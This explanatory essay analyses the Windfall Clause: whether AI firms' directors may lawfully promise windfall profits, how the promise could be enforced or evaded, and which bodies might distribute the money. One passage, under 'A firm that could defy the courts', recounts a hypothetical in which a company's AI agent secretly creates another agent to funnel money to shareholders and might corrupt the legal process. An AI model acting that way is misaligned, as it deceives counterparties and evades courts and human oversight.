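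Such a board could still argue that the gift was in proportion to the company's success. In the 2060 example, the payment is 9.8% of the firm's profit, so it would fall just inside the 10% guide even if a court judged it in hindsight. Under the sample schedule, a firm's payments exceed 10% of its profit only when the profit passes about 1.9% of GWP. They reach 15%, the low end of Kahn's estimate for the Occidental museum, at about 3.8% of GWP. (These thresholds are approximate, because taxable income differs from the profit in a company's accounts.)

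The board could also argue that the company would get more in return. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm earning a windfall during mass unemployment might face punitive taxes or even expropriation. If the clause made either less likely, it would be worth far more to a firm close to a windfall than to one decades away.

A Delaware court might defer to that judgment, but the directors would be asking it to accept a speculative benefit as a fair return for hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that whether signing is in a firm's economic interest is a separate question from whether it is legal. The two questions are nearly separate when the promise is cheap, because almost any plausible benefit will justify it. As the expected cost rises, the legal defence depends more on a convincing business case.

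### Shareholders who sue later

If the directors signed the clause early and a shareholder sued only when the first large payment came due, say in 2060, the suit would probably be too late. Delaware courts reject claims when the plaintiff has unreasonably delayed in suing, and they normally allow three years for a breach of fiduciary duty. The three years begin when the directors commit the alleged wrong, even if the shareholder does not know about it.

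A shareholder might reply that every annual payment is a new wrong, but the Court of Chancery rejected this argument in *Kahn v. Seaboard*. In 1986, Seaboard had made a ten-year contract to charter seven ships, allegedly to benefit insiders. The plaintiffs sued in 1990 and said the wrong was continuing because the company was still performing the contract. According to the court, any wrong had occurred when the contract created enforceable rights, and the later payments were "legal obligations, not wrongs".

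By this reasoning, a clause signed in 2019 would have become largely safe from shareholder lawsuits in 2022, 38 years before the first payment in the example. This timing favors the clause because shareholders can sue only while the expected cost is low and their case is weak, and they lose the right long before the real cost becomes clear.

The three-year limit on challenging the promise is less favorable to shareholders. Open Casebook notes that stockholders who dislike a board's generosity can replace the board. That is a good remedy for annual donations, which new directors can stop, but new directors could not cancel a binding contract. Courts can relax the three-year limit in unusual circumstances, and a board that later enlarged the promise would presumably start a new period for challenging the enlargement.

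If a late challenge went ahead, the shareholder would want an injunction, a court order blocking the payment. The shareholder would have to prove the underlying claim, show that the harm would be irreparable and persuade the court that fairness favours the order. Losing money is not usually irreparable, because a court can award compensation. But Delaware courts appear to treat any threatened breach of fiduciary duty as irreparable harm, so the outcome might well depend on fairness.

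O'Keefe and colleagues think the shareholder would lose at this point, because judges very rarely take away the contractual rights of an innocent outsider. They cite a 2012 case about the sale of the energy company El Paso to its competitor Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the objecting shareholders would probably prove their claim and that the harm was likely irreparable. He still refused to let El Paso seek other buyers in breach of the merger agreement, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to those terms.

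This protection depends on the outsider being innocent. When the cosmetics company Revlon tried to shut out a hostile bidder by giving a friendly one special rights, the Court of Chancery blocked the arrangement even though the friendly bidder had a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the judge did not see that bidder as truly innocent, since it had helped plan the exclusion. A distributor set up by the signatory's executives could face the same suspicion.

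The distributor might also be in a weaker position than the companies in these cases, because those companies were buyers. A ruling on the sale of MGM Grand Hotels, which O'Keefe and colleagues also cite, refers to courts' long-standing deference to people who buy property from a trustee in good faith. A charity that receives a gift has not paid for it, though it may have taken on some duties in return. The cases therefore do not fully support the statement by O'Keefe and colleagues that a court "will not enjoin performance" of the clause. Even if no shareholder could block the payment, the distributor might still have to force an unwilling company to make it.

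### Delaware law since 2020

Delaware has not changed the power to donate. Section 122(9) of the Delaware Code has the same wording that the Oxford report quoted in 2020. Justia's *Subchapter II. Powers* (2025) notes a 2024 act that applies to section 122. The act confirmed that companies can contract with their shareholders about how the company is run, and it did not alter the rules on gifts. In 2025 the legislature gave more protection to transactions in which directors have a personal interest, provided that informed and disinterested directors approve them. That could help a board whose members had ties to the distributor.

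In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should have considered the harm that its business did to investors' other holdings. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Under this reasoning, a board would have to justify the Windfall Clause by identifying a benefit to the company itself, and could not rely on the argument that a calmer and less unequal world would be good for its shareholders' other investments.

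Some large companies have also moved their legal home from Delaware to other states since 2024. Their directors would need advice on the law of the new state.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a public purpose stated in its charter. Under Delaware law, they must also consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, while Alphabet is an ordinary corporation.

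The public benefit corporation form makes the clause much easier to defend. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A promise to share a windfall serves either purpose directly, so the directors would not have to show that the company would earn the money back in goodwill.

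The directors would also have statutory protection similar to the business judgment rule. Their decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

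The difference would matter most when a windfall was close. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have to argue that an expected cost of $288 billion was good for business. Directors of a public benefit corporation could say they had weighed that cost against the public purpose and kept most of the profit for shareholders. It would be hard to call a promise balanced if it left shareholders with almost nothing, but even the highest bracket of the sample schedule takes only half of each extra dollar. There is little case law on how far directors may favour the public.

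The law allows the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI to give away windfall profits but does not require them to. They could decide that spending the money on research would serve humanity better, and people outside the company who disagreed would have no right to sue them for neglecting its purpose.

Alphabet, the only one of the three whose profits have already passed the first threshold in the sample schedule, has less freedom to sign. It could convert to a public benefit corporation if the holders of a majority of its shares approved. Before 2020, Delaware required approval from two thirds.

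### China

O'Keefe and colleagues also looked at Chinese law, but warned that none of them was an expert in it and that their analysis was "preliminary and cursory". They found it, in principle, more favorable to such a promise than Delaware law. Article 5 of the Company Law then in force required companies to observe social morality and "bear social responsibilities". A revised law that took effect in 2024 keeps the substance of that language and adds that companies should consider employees, consumers and the environment.

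Article 5 was aspirational, and courts did not enforce it. Official policy focused more on labour, environmental and similar standards than on charity. China offered a somewhat larger tax incentive for donations than the United States. A company could deduct donations of up to 12% of its annual profit and carry any excess forward to later years. But encouragement to donate does not establish that directors may commit a company to giving away up to half of its additional profits decades later, and the Oxford report leaves that question open.

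Chinese company law may not apply to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent's decisions about the clause, because their parent companies are all in the Cayman Islands. Under Cayman law, directors breach their duty only if no reasonable director could have thought the decision best for the company. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the clause to be lawful there, since Cayman law is broadly similar to Delaware's and may be easier for directors to satisfy.

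## Whether the promise could be enforced

Even if a firm's directors lawfully sign the Windfall Clause, the distributor still has to collect the money, perhaps decades later and from a company that would rather keep it. The distributor will need a valid contract, terms the firm cannot evade, and a court willing to order a meaningful remedy for a breach. American law makes the contract fairly easy to form, but the terms and the remedy are harder to secure.

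### Forming a contract

Courts in the United States and England enforce bargains more readily than gifts. In a bargain, each side gives or promises the other something, which lawyers call consideration, and the two things need not be equal in value. John Bridge, in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, writes that in America a $1 payment from the distributor would be enough. But a judge may treat a token dollar as a pretence. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could offer something more substantial by promising to publicise the firm's giving and set up charitable programmes.

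A distributor that promised nothing in return would have to rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can make a promise binding even if the promisor receives nothing for it. The doctrine applies when a promise leads someone to act, as the promisor should have expected, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. O'Keefe and colleagues take this rule from section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow but are free to reject. In one example, a mother promises her son some land. He gives up his home elsewhere, moves onto the land and improves it, and she must then keep her promise.

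Section 90 treats charities more generously, making a pledge to a charity binding without proof that anyone acted on the pledge. In another example, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The university has continued its fundraising campaign, which is enough to bind the donor's estate.

California and New York are stricter and still require that someone has acted because of the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor or persuading other firms to sign would meet this requirement. That is plausible for a distributor with staff and programmes, but less so for one that exists only on paper. Section 90 also allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires", so a judge could award only what the distributor had spent in reliance on the promise, an amount that would be trivial next to $488 billion a year. A real exchange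 of promises avoids this risk.

The exchange matters even more in England because, as Bridge explains, promissory estoppel there is only a defence and does not give anyone a right to sue. An English firm can make a gift binding by signing a deed, a formal document that needs no consideration, but a court will not then order specific performance (an order to do what was promised rather than pay damages). Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests using a deed and consideration together. It also advises against making the distributor promote the firm's decision to sign, because the competition authority might see the publicity as a signal to rivals. The distributor would therefore do better to offer charitable programmes than publicity.

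### What a court would order

In the simplest case, a firm reports a windfall and refuses to pay. The distributor could claim damages intended to put it in the position it would have been in if the firm had kept its promise. The firm's accounts would show the amount.

Will Greenman, commenting on Bridge's work, asked whether a court might instead value the promise as of the day the firm signed it. On the sample figures, the firm could then replace an obligation of $488 billion a year with a single payment of $649 million. Bridge answered with *Hadley v Baxendale*, a nineteenth-century English case under which damages cover the losses both sides contemplated when they made the contract. Both sides would have had huge payments after a windfall in mind. Greenman agreed that this rule works once the firm has reported its windfall profits.

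Greenman then described a breach that happens earlier. A well-informed shareholder of firm A believes that one of its divisions has a 30% chance of soon developing a product that would trigger the clause, but few others know or believe this. The shareholder gets A to sell the division to firm B, which has not signed the clause, in return for shares in B. A then hands those shares to its own shareholders. They still own part of the division, now through B, but B owes the distributor nothing. The distributor could sue A, but it might have to prove what the division was worth on the day of the sale. Greenman thought a court might be reluctant to believe that a single division would soon be worth more than 1% of GDP.

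The damages would depend almost entirely on how likely the judge thought the payments were. Under the discounting method in the Oxford report, a 30% chance that the division would owe $488 billion a year, starting in five years, was worth about $865 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $29 billion. English courts disregard a lost chance that was no more than "remote speculation", so a more sceptical judge would award nothing.

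Bridge, then a law student, expected judges to underestimate the odds of a windfall because the claim would sound outlandish until it came true. The evidence would also be highly technical, and the firm would control most of it. Market prices might not help the distributor either. A company earning a windfall might be worth $32 trillion, so even if investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion solely because they hoped for an imminent windfall, that valuation would imply a chance of only about 3%.

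The distributor's case also conflicts with the argument that made the promise lawful, that a windfall was very unlikely when the directors signed. English law compensates only for losses that seemed "not unlikely" to follow from a breach when the parties made the contract. If the firm later broke the contract, it could therefore cite its old board papers to argue that the distributor's loss had seemed too unlikely to qualify. The distributor could reply that a breach was always likely to deprive it of its chance of payment, however small that chance was at first, and that the chance had since grown. This seems the better argument, but no court has considered it for a promise like this one.

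Delay might help the distributor. If it first asks for specific performance, an English court may assess damages at a later date. The windfall may have arrived by then, in which case the court would not have to predict it.

### Whether breaking the contract would pay

Bridge concluded that a firm on the verge of a windfall would usually do better to break the contract, because it would then pay only if the distributor won a claim against it. Economists call this efficient breach.

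Suppose the firm owes $488 billion, expects to spend $10 billion on lawyers and has a 60% chance of losing in court. Breaking the promise would cost it $303 billion on average, $185 billion less than paying what it owes. Paying would be cheaper only if the distributor had more than about a 98% chance of winning the full amount.

As Bridge acknowledged, this calculation leaves out goodwill, political risk and the possibility that the people running the firm want to keep their word. The same calculation would apply to any large debt, yet companies that can pay their debts usually do, because a lender with a clear claim nearly always wins, often with interest, and the borrower will want to borrow again. The temptation to break the Windfall Clause therefore depends on how clear the distributor's claim is. It would be modest once audited accounts showed a windfall, and strong in a case like Greenman's.

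Specific performance would remove much of the temptation, because the judge would not have to estimate what the promise will be worth. But English courts grant it only when damages are inadequate, most often when the promise concerns something unique, such as a piece of land. The clause is a promise of money, so a court might consider damages adequate even if it was likely to set them too low. A court also will not force a firm to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith. If firm B knew nothing of the shareholder's plan, the distributor could not recover the division once it was sold.

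### Bridge's proposed repairs

Bridge suggested that the contract should send disputes about the odds of a windfall to a panel of experts. Courts rarely overturn the decisions of such panels, and experts in AI and economics might be less easily surprised than a judge. But the firm would push for sceptics on the panel, the experts would disagree widely, and the firm would still know more about its own technology than any of them.

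He also proposed a term in which both sides agree that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the firm could not argue otherwise in court. He thought a court would more likely than not refuse to apply the term, on the ground that it imposed a penalty. He did not discuss another drawback. His sample wording has the firm accept that it is reasonable to expect a windfall, and a shareholder suing the directors for giving away too much could use that as strong evidence.

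The contract could instead fix the damages in advance, as Greenman suggested, though he thought the distributor would still prefer specific performance. English courts will not enforce an agreed sum that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. A sum of $100 billion, payable on the sale of a division that might turn out to be worthless, could well fail that test. The distributor could respond that courts presume that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power are the best judges of their own interests. A percentage of the sale price would be easier to defend than a flat sum, but the distributor would recover little if the price was low.

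A term making specific performance the main remedy probably would not bind an English judge, since the courts are protective of their discretion, but it might discourage a breach. Bridge was more confident that a promise of shares could be enforced. English courts treat some shares as unique, so if the firm had promised a special class of shares that the distributor could not buy elsewhere, a judge would be more likely to order the firm to issue them.

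*England & Wales & Windfalls* makes the most practical suggestion, which is to ban particular evasions outright and require advance warning of risky deals. For example, the firm could have to give a day's notice before transferring intellectual property to another company in return for shares. The distributor could then ask for an injunction before the sale, which would avoid having to value anything or recover property from an innocent buyer. A day is very little time to understand a complicated deal, and a firm determined to cheat might not give notice. But that would be a clear breach, which is much easier to prove than bad faith.

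Bridge did not think these measures solved the problem, and recommended that a barrister check his analysis. He studied remedies only in English law but expected similar difficulties in other countries whose law descends from it, including the United States. He shelved the project in 2023.

### Getting around the contract

A firm could also try to avoid the payment without openly refusing it. The simplest way would be to let an affiliated company earn the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign for the whole group and add up the profits of all its subsidiaries, so that dividing profits among them would not reduce the payment. Some multinationals have cut their tax bills by keeping profits abroad, but the clause could count profits wherever the group earned them.

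This should work well inside a single corporate group, but it works less well when ownership is looser. A founder might personally control two companies that have no common parent, and a contract signed by one would not bind the other. A firm could also own 49% of the company that earned the windfall, and its accounts would then normally include only part of the profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect American law to catch some of these schemes. Moving assets to keep them from a creditor can be a fraudulent conveyance, which a court can undo, and American contracts carry an implied duty to perform in good faith. English judges are much less willing to recognise such a duty. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, the Court of Appeal considered an express good-faith clause only once in a decade and interpreted it very narrowly. An English version of the Windfall Clause would have to state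 its purpose at the start and spell out what good faith requires in particular situations.

The main danger is that a signatory could hand valuable assets to its shareholders before the windfall, as firm A did in Greenman's example. At that stage the obligation is only a possibility and may appear in the accounts as little or nothing. Paying out the windfall profits early as dividends would not help the signatory much. A Delaware company can pay dividends only from its surplus, after allowing for its debts, and a binding obligation to the distributor would be one of them. Dividends would also not reduce the bill, since a company calculates its profit before paying them.

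Greenman also worried that a firm might buy assets from its own shareholders at inflated prices, which would give them money while raising its costs. Bridge thought this would be an obvious case of bad faith, because shareholders were unlikely to own anything worth more than 0.1% of GDP. But some shareholders of AI developers are now also major suppliers, as Alphabet is to Anthropic. A developer could overpay such a shareholder slightly on many ordinary contracts, and the distributor would need detailed access to the developer's books to notice. The other shareholders would have a reason to object, since they would get none of the overpayment.

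### Selling the AI before the windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the worry that a signatory would sell its AI to a firm that had not signed. In their example, the distributor would receive two thirds of the AI's value and the shareholders would keep one third, or $3 trillion if the AI is worth $9 trillion. The sale price would count as profit and be split the same way, so a sale at $6 trillion would leave the shareholders with only $2 trillion. They would gain only if the buyer paid more than $9 trillion, and then the distributor would also receive more.

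The argument is sound if the clause takes the same share of the sale price as it would have taken of the later profits. Under the sample schedule, the shares would differ because the rate rises with the size of a single year's profit.

This makes a late sale very unattractive. Under the simple assumptions that O'Keefe and colleagues use elsewhere, an AI business earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 would be worth about $50 trillion. The firm would owe about 10% of each year's profit if it kept the business, but about $16.4 trillion, or a third of the price, if it sold the business in 2060 and the whole price counted as profit.

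An early sale has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of being worth $9 trillion and is otherwise worthless, so a fair price is $90 billion. If the firm keeps the AI, the shareholders have a 1% chance of keeping $3 trillion, which gives them an expected $30 billion. If the firm has no other profits and sells the AI in 2026 for $90 billion, the price is below the first threshold of about $126 billion, so the distributor gets nothing. The shareholders would be better off selling at any price above $30 billion, even one far below the fair price.

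O'Keefe and colleagues argue that selling too cheaply would breach the directors' duties to shareholders. In this example, though, those duties would give the directors a reason to sell. No one would have to lie about the AI's value or hide the deal, and the sale might not breach the contract unless the drafters had ruled it out.

The clause could allow the firm to sell important AI assets only to a buyer that accepts the same clause. The firm would probably resist a rule that covered every licence and sale, since these are part of its ordinary business, but it might accept one limited to its most capable systems. If the firm broke the rule, a buyer that did not know about it could still keep what it had bought. Bridge wondered whether publicising the clause widely would make it harder for buyers to claim ignorance, although in Britain this would conflict with his advice to keep quiet about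 who had signed.

### Whether a firm could outspend the distributor

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general objection in a 2020 critique that O'Keefe later published with his permission. Leike argued that if a signatory earned $11 trillion in a year, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause would have to anticipate the firm's lawyers, and even if they spent $10 million doing so, the firm could outspend them by a million to one.

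Leike knew of no legal fight in which one side had outspent the other by a million to one. In the American tobacco litigation of the 1990s, the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so the tobacco companies could not have outspent them by anything close to that ratio. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 over ten years and largely represented themselves. That ratio was still below a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later held that the trial had been unfair. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether a legal system would hold up at a million to one.

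He admitted that he had invented his numbers. The $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's original idea, in which a firm gives away everything above $1 trillion, but it is too high for the Oxford proposal. Under the Oxford proposal's sample schedule, a firm with $11 trillion of profit in 2060 would owe about $1.7 trillion. That is still far more than anyone has spent on a lawsuit, so the objection does not depend on the exact figure.

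A better reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. One commenter on the critique said that once a firm has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, the outcome of a case depends more on the judge and the facts than on further spending. Another suggested that states and other rich organisations might fund the distributor's case. O'Keefe agreed with the second commenter and said this was partly why the critique did not persuade him.

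He also described ways to strengthen the distributor. The clause should name one recipient or a few, because billions of beneficiaries would struggle to organise a lawsuit, while a single recipient would have a strong reason to sue. The firm should have to pay the legal fees of anyone trying to enforce the clause. The contract could borrow standard terms from loan agreements, such as duties to keep proper accounts, to compensate the other side for certain losses and to stay in a particular jurisdiction.

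The loan terms would be useful, but a lender is in a stronger position than the distributor. The lender has handed over a definite sum, and a loan agreement usually lets it demand that sum back as soon as the borrower breaks an important term. The distributor has lent nothing, so before a windfall it has no fixed sum to demand, which brings back the problem of calculating damages.

O'Keefe's preferred solution was to turn the right to payment into a tradable security. The distributor could then sell part of it to pay lawyers long before the first windfall payment. If investors had accepted the 2019 estimate of $649 million for the whole claim, selling 2% of it would have raised about $13 million, more than the drafting budget in Leike's example. The claim would gain value as a windfall approached, and its owners would have the money and the motive to defend it. However, these investors would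 receive part of a windfall meant for the public.

### A firm that could defy the courts

All of these measures depend on the firm obeying a judgment and not bribing or threatening its way out of one. To reduce the risk of evasion, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a stable record of enforcement, and giving the distributor both a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

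In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe describes how AI could make such a contract harder to enforce. He imagines two leading developers that agree to share their profits. One developer has an AI agent whose goal is to maximise the company's share value. The agent creates a second agent, which secretly earns money and sends it straight to the shareholders. Because the money never passes through the company, the other developer would have trouble recovering it even after discovering the scheme. The first agent might also corrupt the legal process.

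O'Keefe proposed making the AI part of the agreement. Each developer would promise to use only advanced agents that obey the law, and would let a neutral inspector check those agents confidentially. It would also instruct its agents to treat the agreement as binding on them. Neither side could use AI against the other in a dispute unless both had free and equal access to it. He thought the result "would probably not be watertight". The arrangement depends on inspectors being able to tell whether an agent will obey the law after the inspection, when the rewards for breaking it may be much larger.

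A powerful firm might escape the obligation legally if it persuaded the legislature to cancel it, perhaps by arguing that the country should not let so much money go abroad. A private contract offers little protection against a government that sides with the firm.

### A contract written for a different world

Even an honest firm and an honest court might struggle to apply the clause if AI had transformed the economy. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* separates three difficulties. The parties may know the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, as with a coin toss. They may not know what the outcomes are, as with a die that has an unknown number of sides. Or they may know the outcome but have no experience of it, like someone about to visit Uzbekistan for the first time. Ordinary drafting handles the first difficulty well, because the parties can specify what happens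 in each case, but the Windfall Clause has to deal with all three.

American law sometimes excuses a party when events destroy a basic assumption of the contract. A signatory is unlikely to be excused merely because it owes an enormous sum. O'Keefe gives the example of a shipowner who agrees to carry wheat to Iran for a flat rate, after which the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. The shipowner must still deliver the wheat. A signatory would have an even weaker excuse, since the clause is written for a windfall and the firm could not claim to have assumed there would never be one. It might have a better case if money had lost most of its uses, or if governments already met everyone's needs.

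Vague terms would adapt more easily to a changed world, but courts may refuse to enforce them. O'Keefe contrasts two American publishing cases. One court upheld a duty to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because it could look to the standards of the book trade. Another refused to enforce a promise to use "best efforts" to agree on a new contract because it had nothing to measure those efforts against. No industry has customs for sharing a windfall, so a promise to share one "fairly" would probably be unenforceable for the same reason.

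The parties could agree to renegotiate if circumstances changed, but this would not oblige them to reach a new agreement. The firm would also have far more bargaining power after a windfall than it had when it signed. O'Keefe recommends setting a default that restores the balance if the talks fail. The original payment schedule could be that default, since the firm would then gain nothing by stalling.

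If the parties could not settle a dispute themselves, outsiders could decide it. O'Keefe prefers not to name individual experts far in advance, because they may die, retire or acquire a conflict of interest. An expert's decision also usually needs a further court judgment or arbitral award before anyone can enforce it. In arbitration, the parties choose a private tribunal in place of a court. An international treaty makes arbitral awards enforceable in many countries, so arbitration would suit a firm with assets around the world.

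The arbitrators would need some freedom to adapt the contract, but every such power would also give the firm something to dispute. One compromise would let them replace a measure that had stopped working, such as gross world product, but not reduce the rates. The contract would also have to name a body to appoint them, and that body would have to exist and be willing to act when the windfall came.

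## Who would receive and control the money

A distributor that gave away $488 billion in a year would give more than all American donors combined did in 2018, when they gave about $428 billion. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that a body of that size would look less like a charity and more like a "para-government institution". O'Keefe and colleagues set out four tests for a recipient, outlined three bodies that might pass them, and left the choice to later negotiation.

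### Four tests for a distributor

An effective distributor does as much good as possible with each dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that people disagree about what counts as good. They also mention the narrower goal of repairing the harm that AI does. A fund with that goal might help an accountant in Ohio who was laid off because of AI before a much poorer family in Malawi who had no jobs for AI to replace.

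Accountability means that the people in charge cannot steer the money towards themselves or their own countries. The suggested safeguards include written reasons for important decisions, a rule that at least two people approve each payment, and rewards for whistleblowers.

Legitimacy requires that everyone has some voice, since the money is meant for everyone. People could elect some of the decision-makers, for instance, or have the right to challenge them in court.

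Finally, firms will sign only if they find the arrangement acceptable. A distributor could offer them publicity or some influence over the spending, although executives who direct the gifts benefit personally.

These tests can conflict. The most effective projects are mostly in the poorest countries, so a fund that chose projects only for their effectiveness would spend nothing in Japan or France, and people there might object. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing every country a set amount each year, possibly in proportion to its population.

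The choice of formula greatly affects how much each country gets. Suppose the fund reserved a fifth of the $488 billion, about $98 billion, for this guarantee. If it divided the money equally among 195 countries, each would get about $500 million, or roughly $50,000 for each person in Tuvalu and 35 cents for each person in India. If it divided the money by population, every country would get about $12 per person. Rich countries, with about a sixth of the world's people, would then receive $16 billion that could have done more good elsewhere. That is about 3% of the year's money, a modest price if it stops rich countries from obstructing the fund. (The calculations in this section are the author's own.)

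Elections create a harder conflict, because managers who need votes have a reason to favour their own voters.

### An expert grant-making fund

Under the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, the firm would pay a board of managers with expertise in fields such as public health, economics and psychology. The board would make grants only to highly cost-effective projects that improve welfare anywhere in the world. O’Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the welfare of animals and future generations would count, a decision that could change where most of the money goes.

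Most of the safeguards are meant to prevent bribery and national favouritism. Several managers would have to approve each grant, or any one of them could veto a suspicious one. The managers would come from and live in different countries, and could not approve a grant that mainly benefited their home country or the country they lived in. A limit on the money going to any one country would keep a government that corrupted one manager from taking much. The managers might also vote anonymously, which would make them harder to threaten but would prevent the public from knowing who had approved a bad grant.

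Managers could earn bonuses based on an independent auditor's estimate of how many years of healthy life their grants had bought per dollar over the previous two years. Such a short period would encourage managers to fund mosquito nets rather than research on a vaccine that might take fifteen years, even if the vaccine would save more lives.

The sketch calls for a procedure to remove corrupt managers but does not specify who would run it or who would appoint the managers. This is its most serious gap, because a board that chose its own successors could control hundreds of billions of dollars a year for decades.

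The firm would be publicly associated with successful projects. The fund could be obliged to supply videos and reports for the firm's publicity, and could require grant recipients to say where the money came from.

### Contract plaintiffs

In the United States, the state's attorney general is usually responsible for suing a charity's managers if they misuse its money. *Enforcing the Duties of Nonprofit Fiduciaries* (Morrison, 2015) explains why this often works badly. Attorneys general have small staffs and many other duties, and only twenty states had a division for charities. Most attorneys general are elected and win few votes by supervising charities. When a case could win votes, the incentive can be just as bad. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, was running for governor while he investigated and negotiated with the charitable trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company.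 His television advertisements claimed that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs.

Public officials can achieve more when a case is prominent. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. Outsiders who wanted more had to petition these officials. In a letter publicised by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, a coalition of nonprofits asked California's attorney general to commission an independent valuation of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets and check its board for conflicts of interest.

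The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed a private alternative in *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* (1999). A charity or its founders would hire an independent party to monitor the managers, and the charter would give that party the right to sue if the managers neglected the charity's purpose. Manne expected competition for the work to keep the monitors honest. O'Keefe and colleagues call these monitors "contract plaintiffs" and suggest them for the grant-making fund.

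The fund's managers would probably choose a lenient monitor if they could hire and dismiss their own. If the founding firm chose the monitor, it could use the monitor to harass a fund that was pressing for payment. The charter should therefore fix the monitor's fee and let someone independent of both the managers and the firm choose the monitor.

There is some evidence that letting donors sue improves charities. *Valuing the Right to Sue* (Galle, 2017) compared private foundations under state laws that let donors sue with foundations under laws that did not. Where donors could sue, foundations received substantially more in donations and spent a smaller share of their budgets on administration. The effects were smaller and less certain for large charities that run their own programmes. The Windfall Fund would resemble a foundation, so the stronger findings may apply to it. But its income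 would be fixed by contract, so it could not attract more money by behaving well, and a hired monitor has less at stake than a donor.

Contract plaintiffs would also be better at stopping theft than at stopping waste. Courts apply the business judgment rule to charities too, and Morrison writes that in practice they hold charity directors to an even lower standard than company directors. A monitor could probably win a case against a manager who sent grants to his brother's company, but would probably lose one against a board that had honestly chosen second-rate projects.

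### A trust for everyone

The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. (A separate organisation later adopted the name.) The firm would pay the trust, and the trustees would distribute the money or invest some of it for later. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he had worked out the idea with the institute's Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown. Because a trust with eight billion beneficiaries would be hard to manage, he suggested perhaps one trust for every 100,000 people. That would mean 80,000 trusts, each with about $6.1 million a year to distribute.

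Divided equally among eight billion people, the $488 billion payment comes to:

$488.12 billion ÷ 8 billion ≈ $61 a year each

This is about three weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day. Most people in rich countries would hardly notice it, and it would not replace anyone's wages.

If a grant-making fund spent the same sum on the poorest tenth of the world's people, it would have $610 for each of them, or more than $3,000 for a family of five. It could also pay for malaria prevention and deworming, which the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, found more cost-effective than cash grants. But that finding applies to charity on its present scale. The world spends only a few billion dollars a year on fighting malaria, so the best health programmes would soon have all the money they could use, and most of the $488 billion would have to go elsewhere. The fund's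 main advantage would be its ability to concentrate on the poor. It could also pay for research that individuals would not fund with a $61 dividend.

Equal payments leave less to the judgement of officials, which reduces the opportunity for corruption. They also become more useful as the windfall grows. If a firm's profits reached 20% of world output in 2060, the sample schedule would yield about $18 trillion, or $2,280 for each of eight billion people, which would transform the lives of the poor even without targeting.

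O'Keefe and colleagues expect beneficiaries to hold the trustees to account through ordinary trust law. This may not work if the trust counts as a charity. In *Hadassah Academic College v. Hadassah, The Women's Zionist Organization of America, Inc*, an Israeli college sued a New York charity for withholding money that donors had wanted it to receive. A federal district court dismissed the suit, and the appeals court affirmed, because New York does not let a merely possible beneficiary of a charitable trust enforce it. The exception is for people who are entitled to preference in receiving the money and belong to a small, sharply defined group, so it would not cover humanity as a whole.

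A private trust that promised each person a fixed share would give people a much clearer right to sue. But the firm's promise might then lose the favourable treatment that American law gives to charitable pledges. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the trust could qualify as charitable. Few people would hire a lawyer over $61, so the trust, like the grant-making fund, would need class actions or a contract plaintiff. Another safeguard is to set up trusts in several countries and stop paying any that became corrupt, but this would require someone to judge which trusts were corrupt.

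The firm would gain goodwill from everyone who received a payment. The trust might also offer to buy the firm or some of its assets, perhaps after a majority of beneficiaries agreed. This purchase would return part of the windfall to the firm's investors.

### A fund for AI projects

The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations set for 2030 and which include ending hunger. The firm would pay an Oversight Body, which would divide the money among specialised teams called pods. Separate pods might work on health, the environment and infrastructure. Each could hire researchers, collect data and pay for computing. A pod could also deal with the effects of AI, for example by paying people who had lost their jobs to study or do community work. If the world met the goals before a windfall came, the fund could turn to other widely accepted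 aims, such as those in human rights treaties.

National governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would share the seats on the Oversight Body. This is the only sketch that specifies who would govern. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the body would be hard to corrupt because it could release money only to pods, which would spend it independently. But the body could also merge pods, close them or change their budgets, so a pod that displeased it could lose its independence. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that someone suing under the contract could challenge improper decisions. The sketch includes no procedure for removing the body's members.

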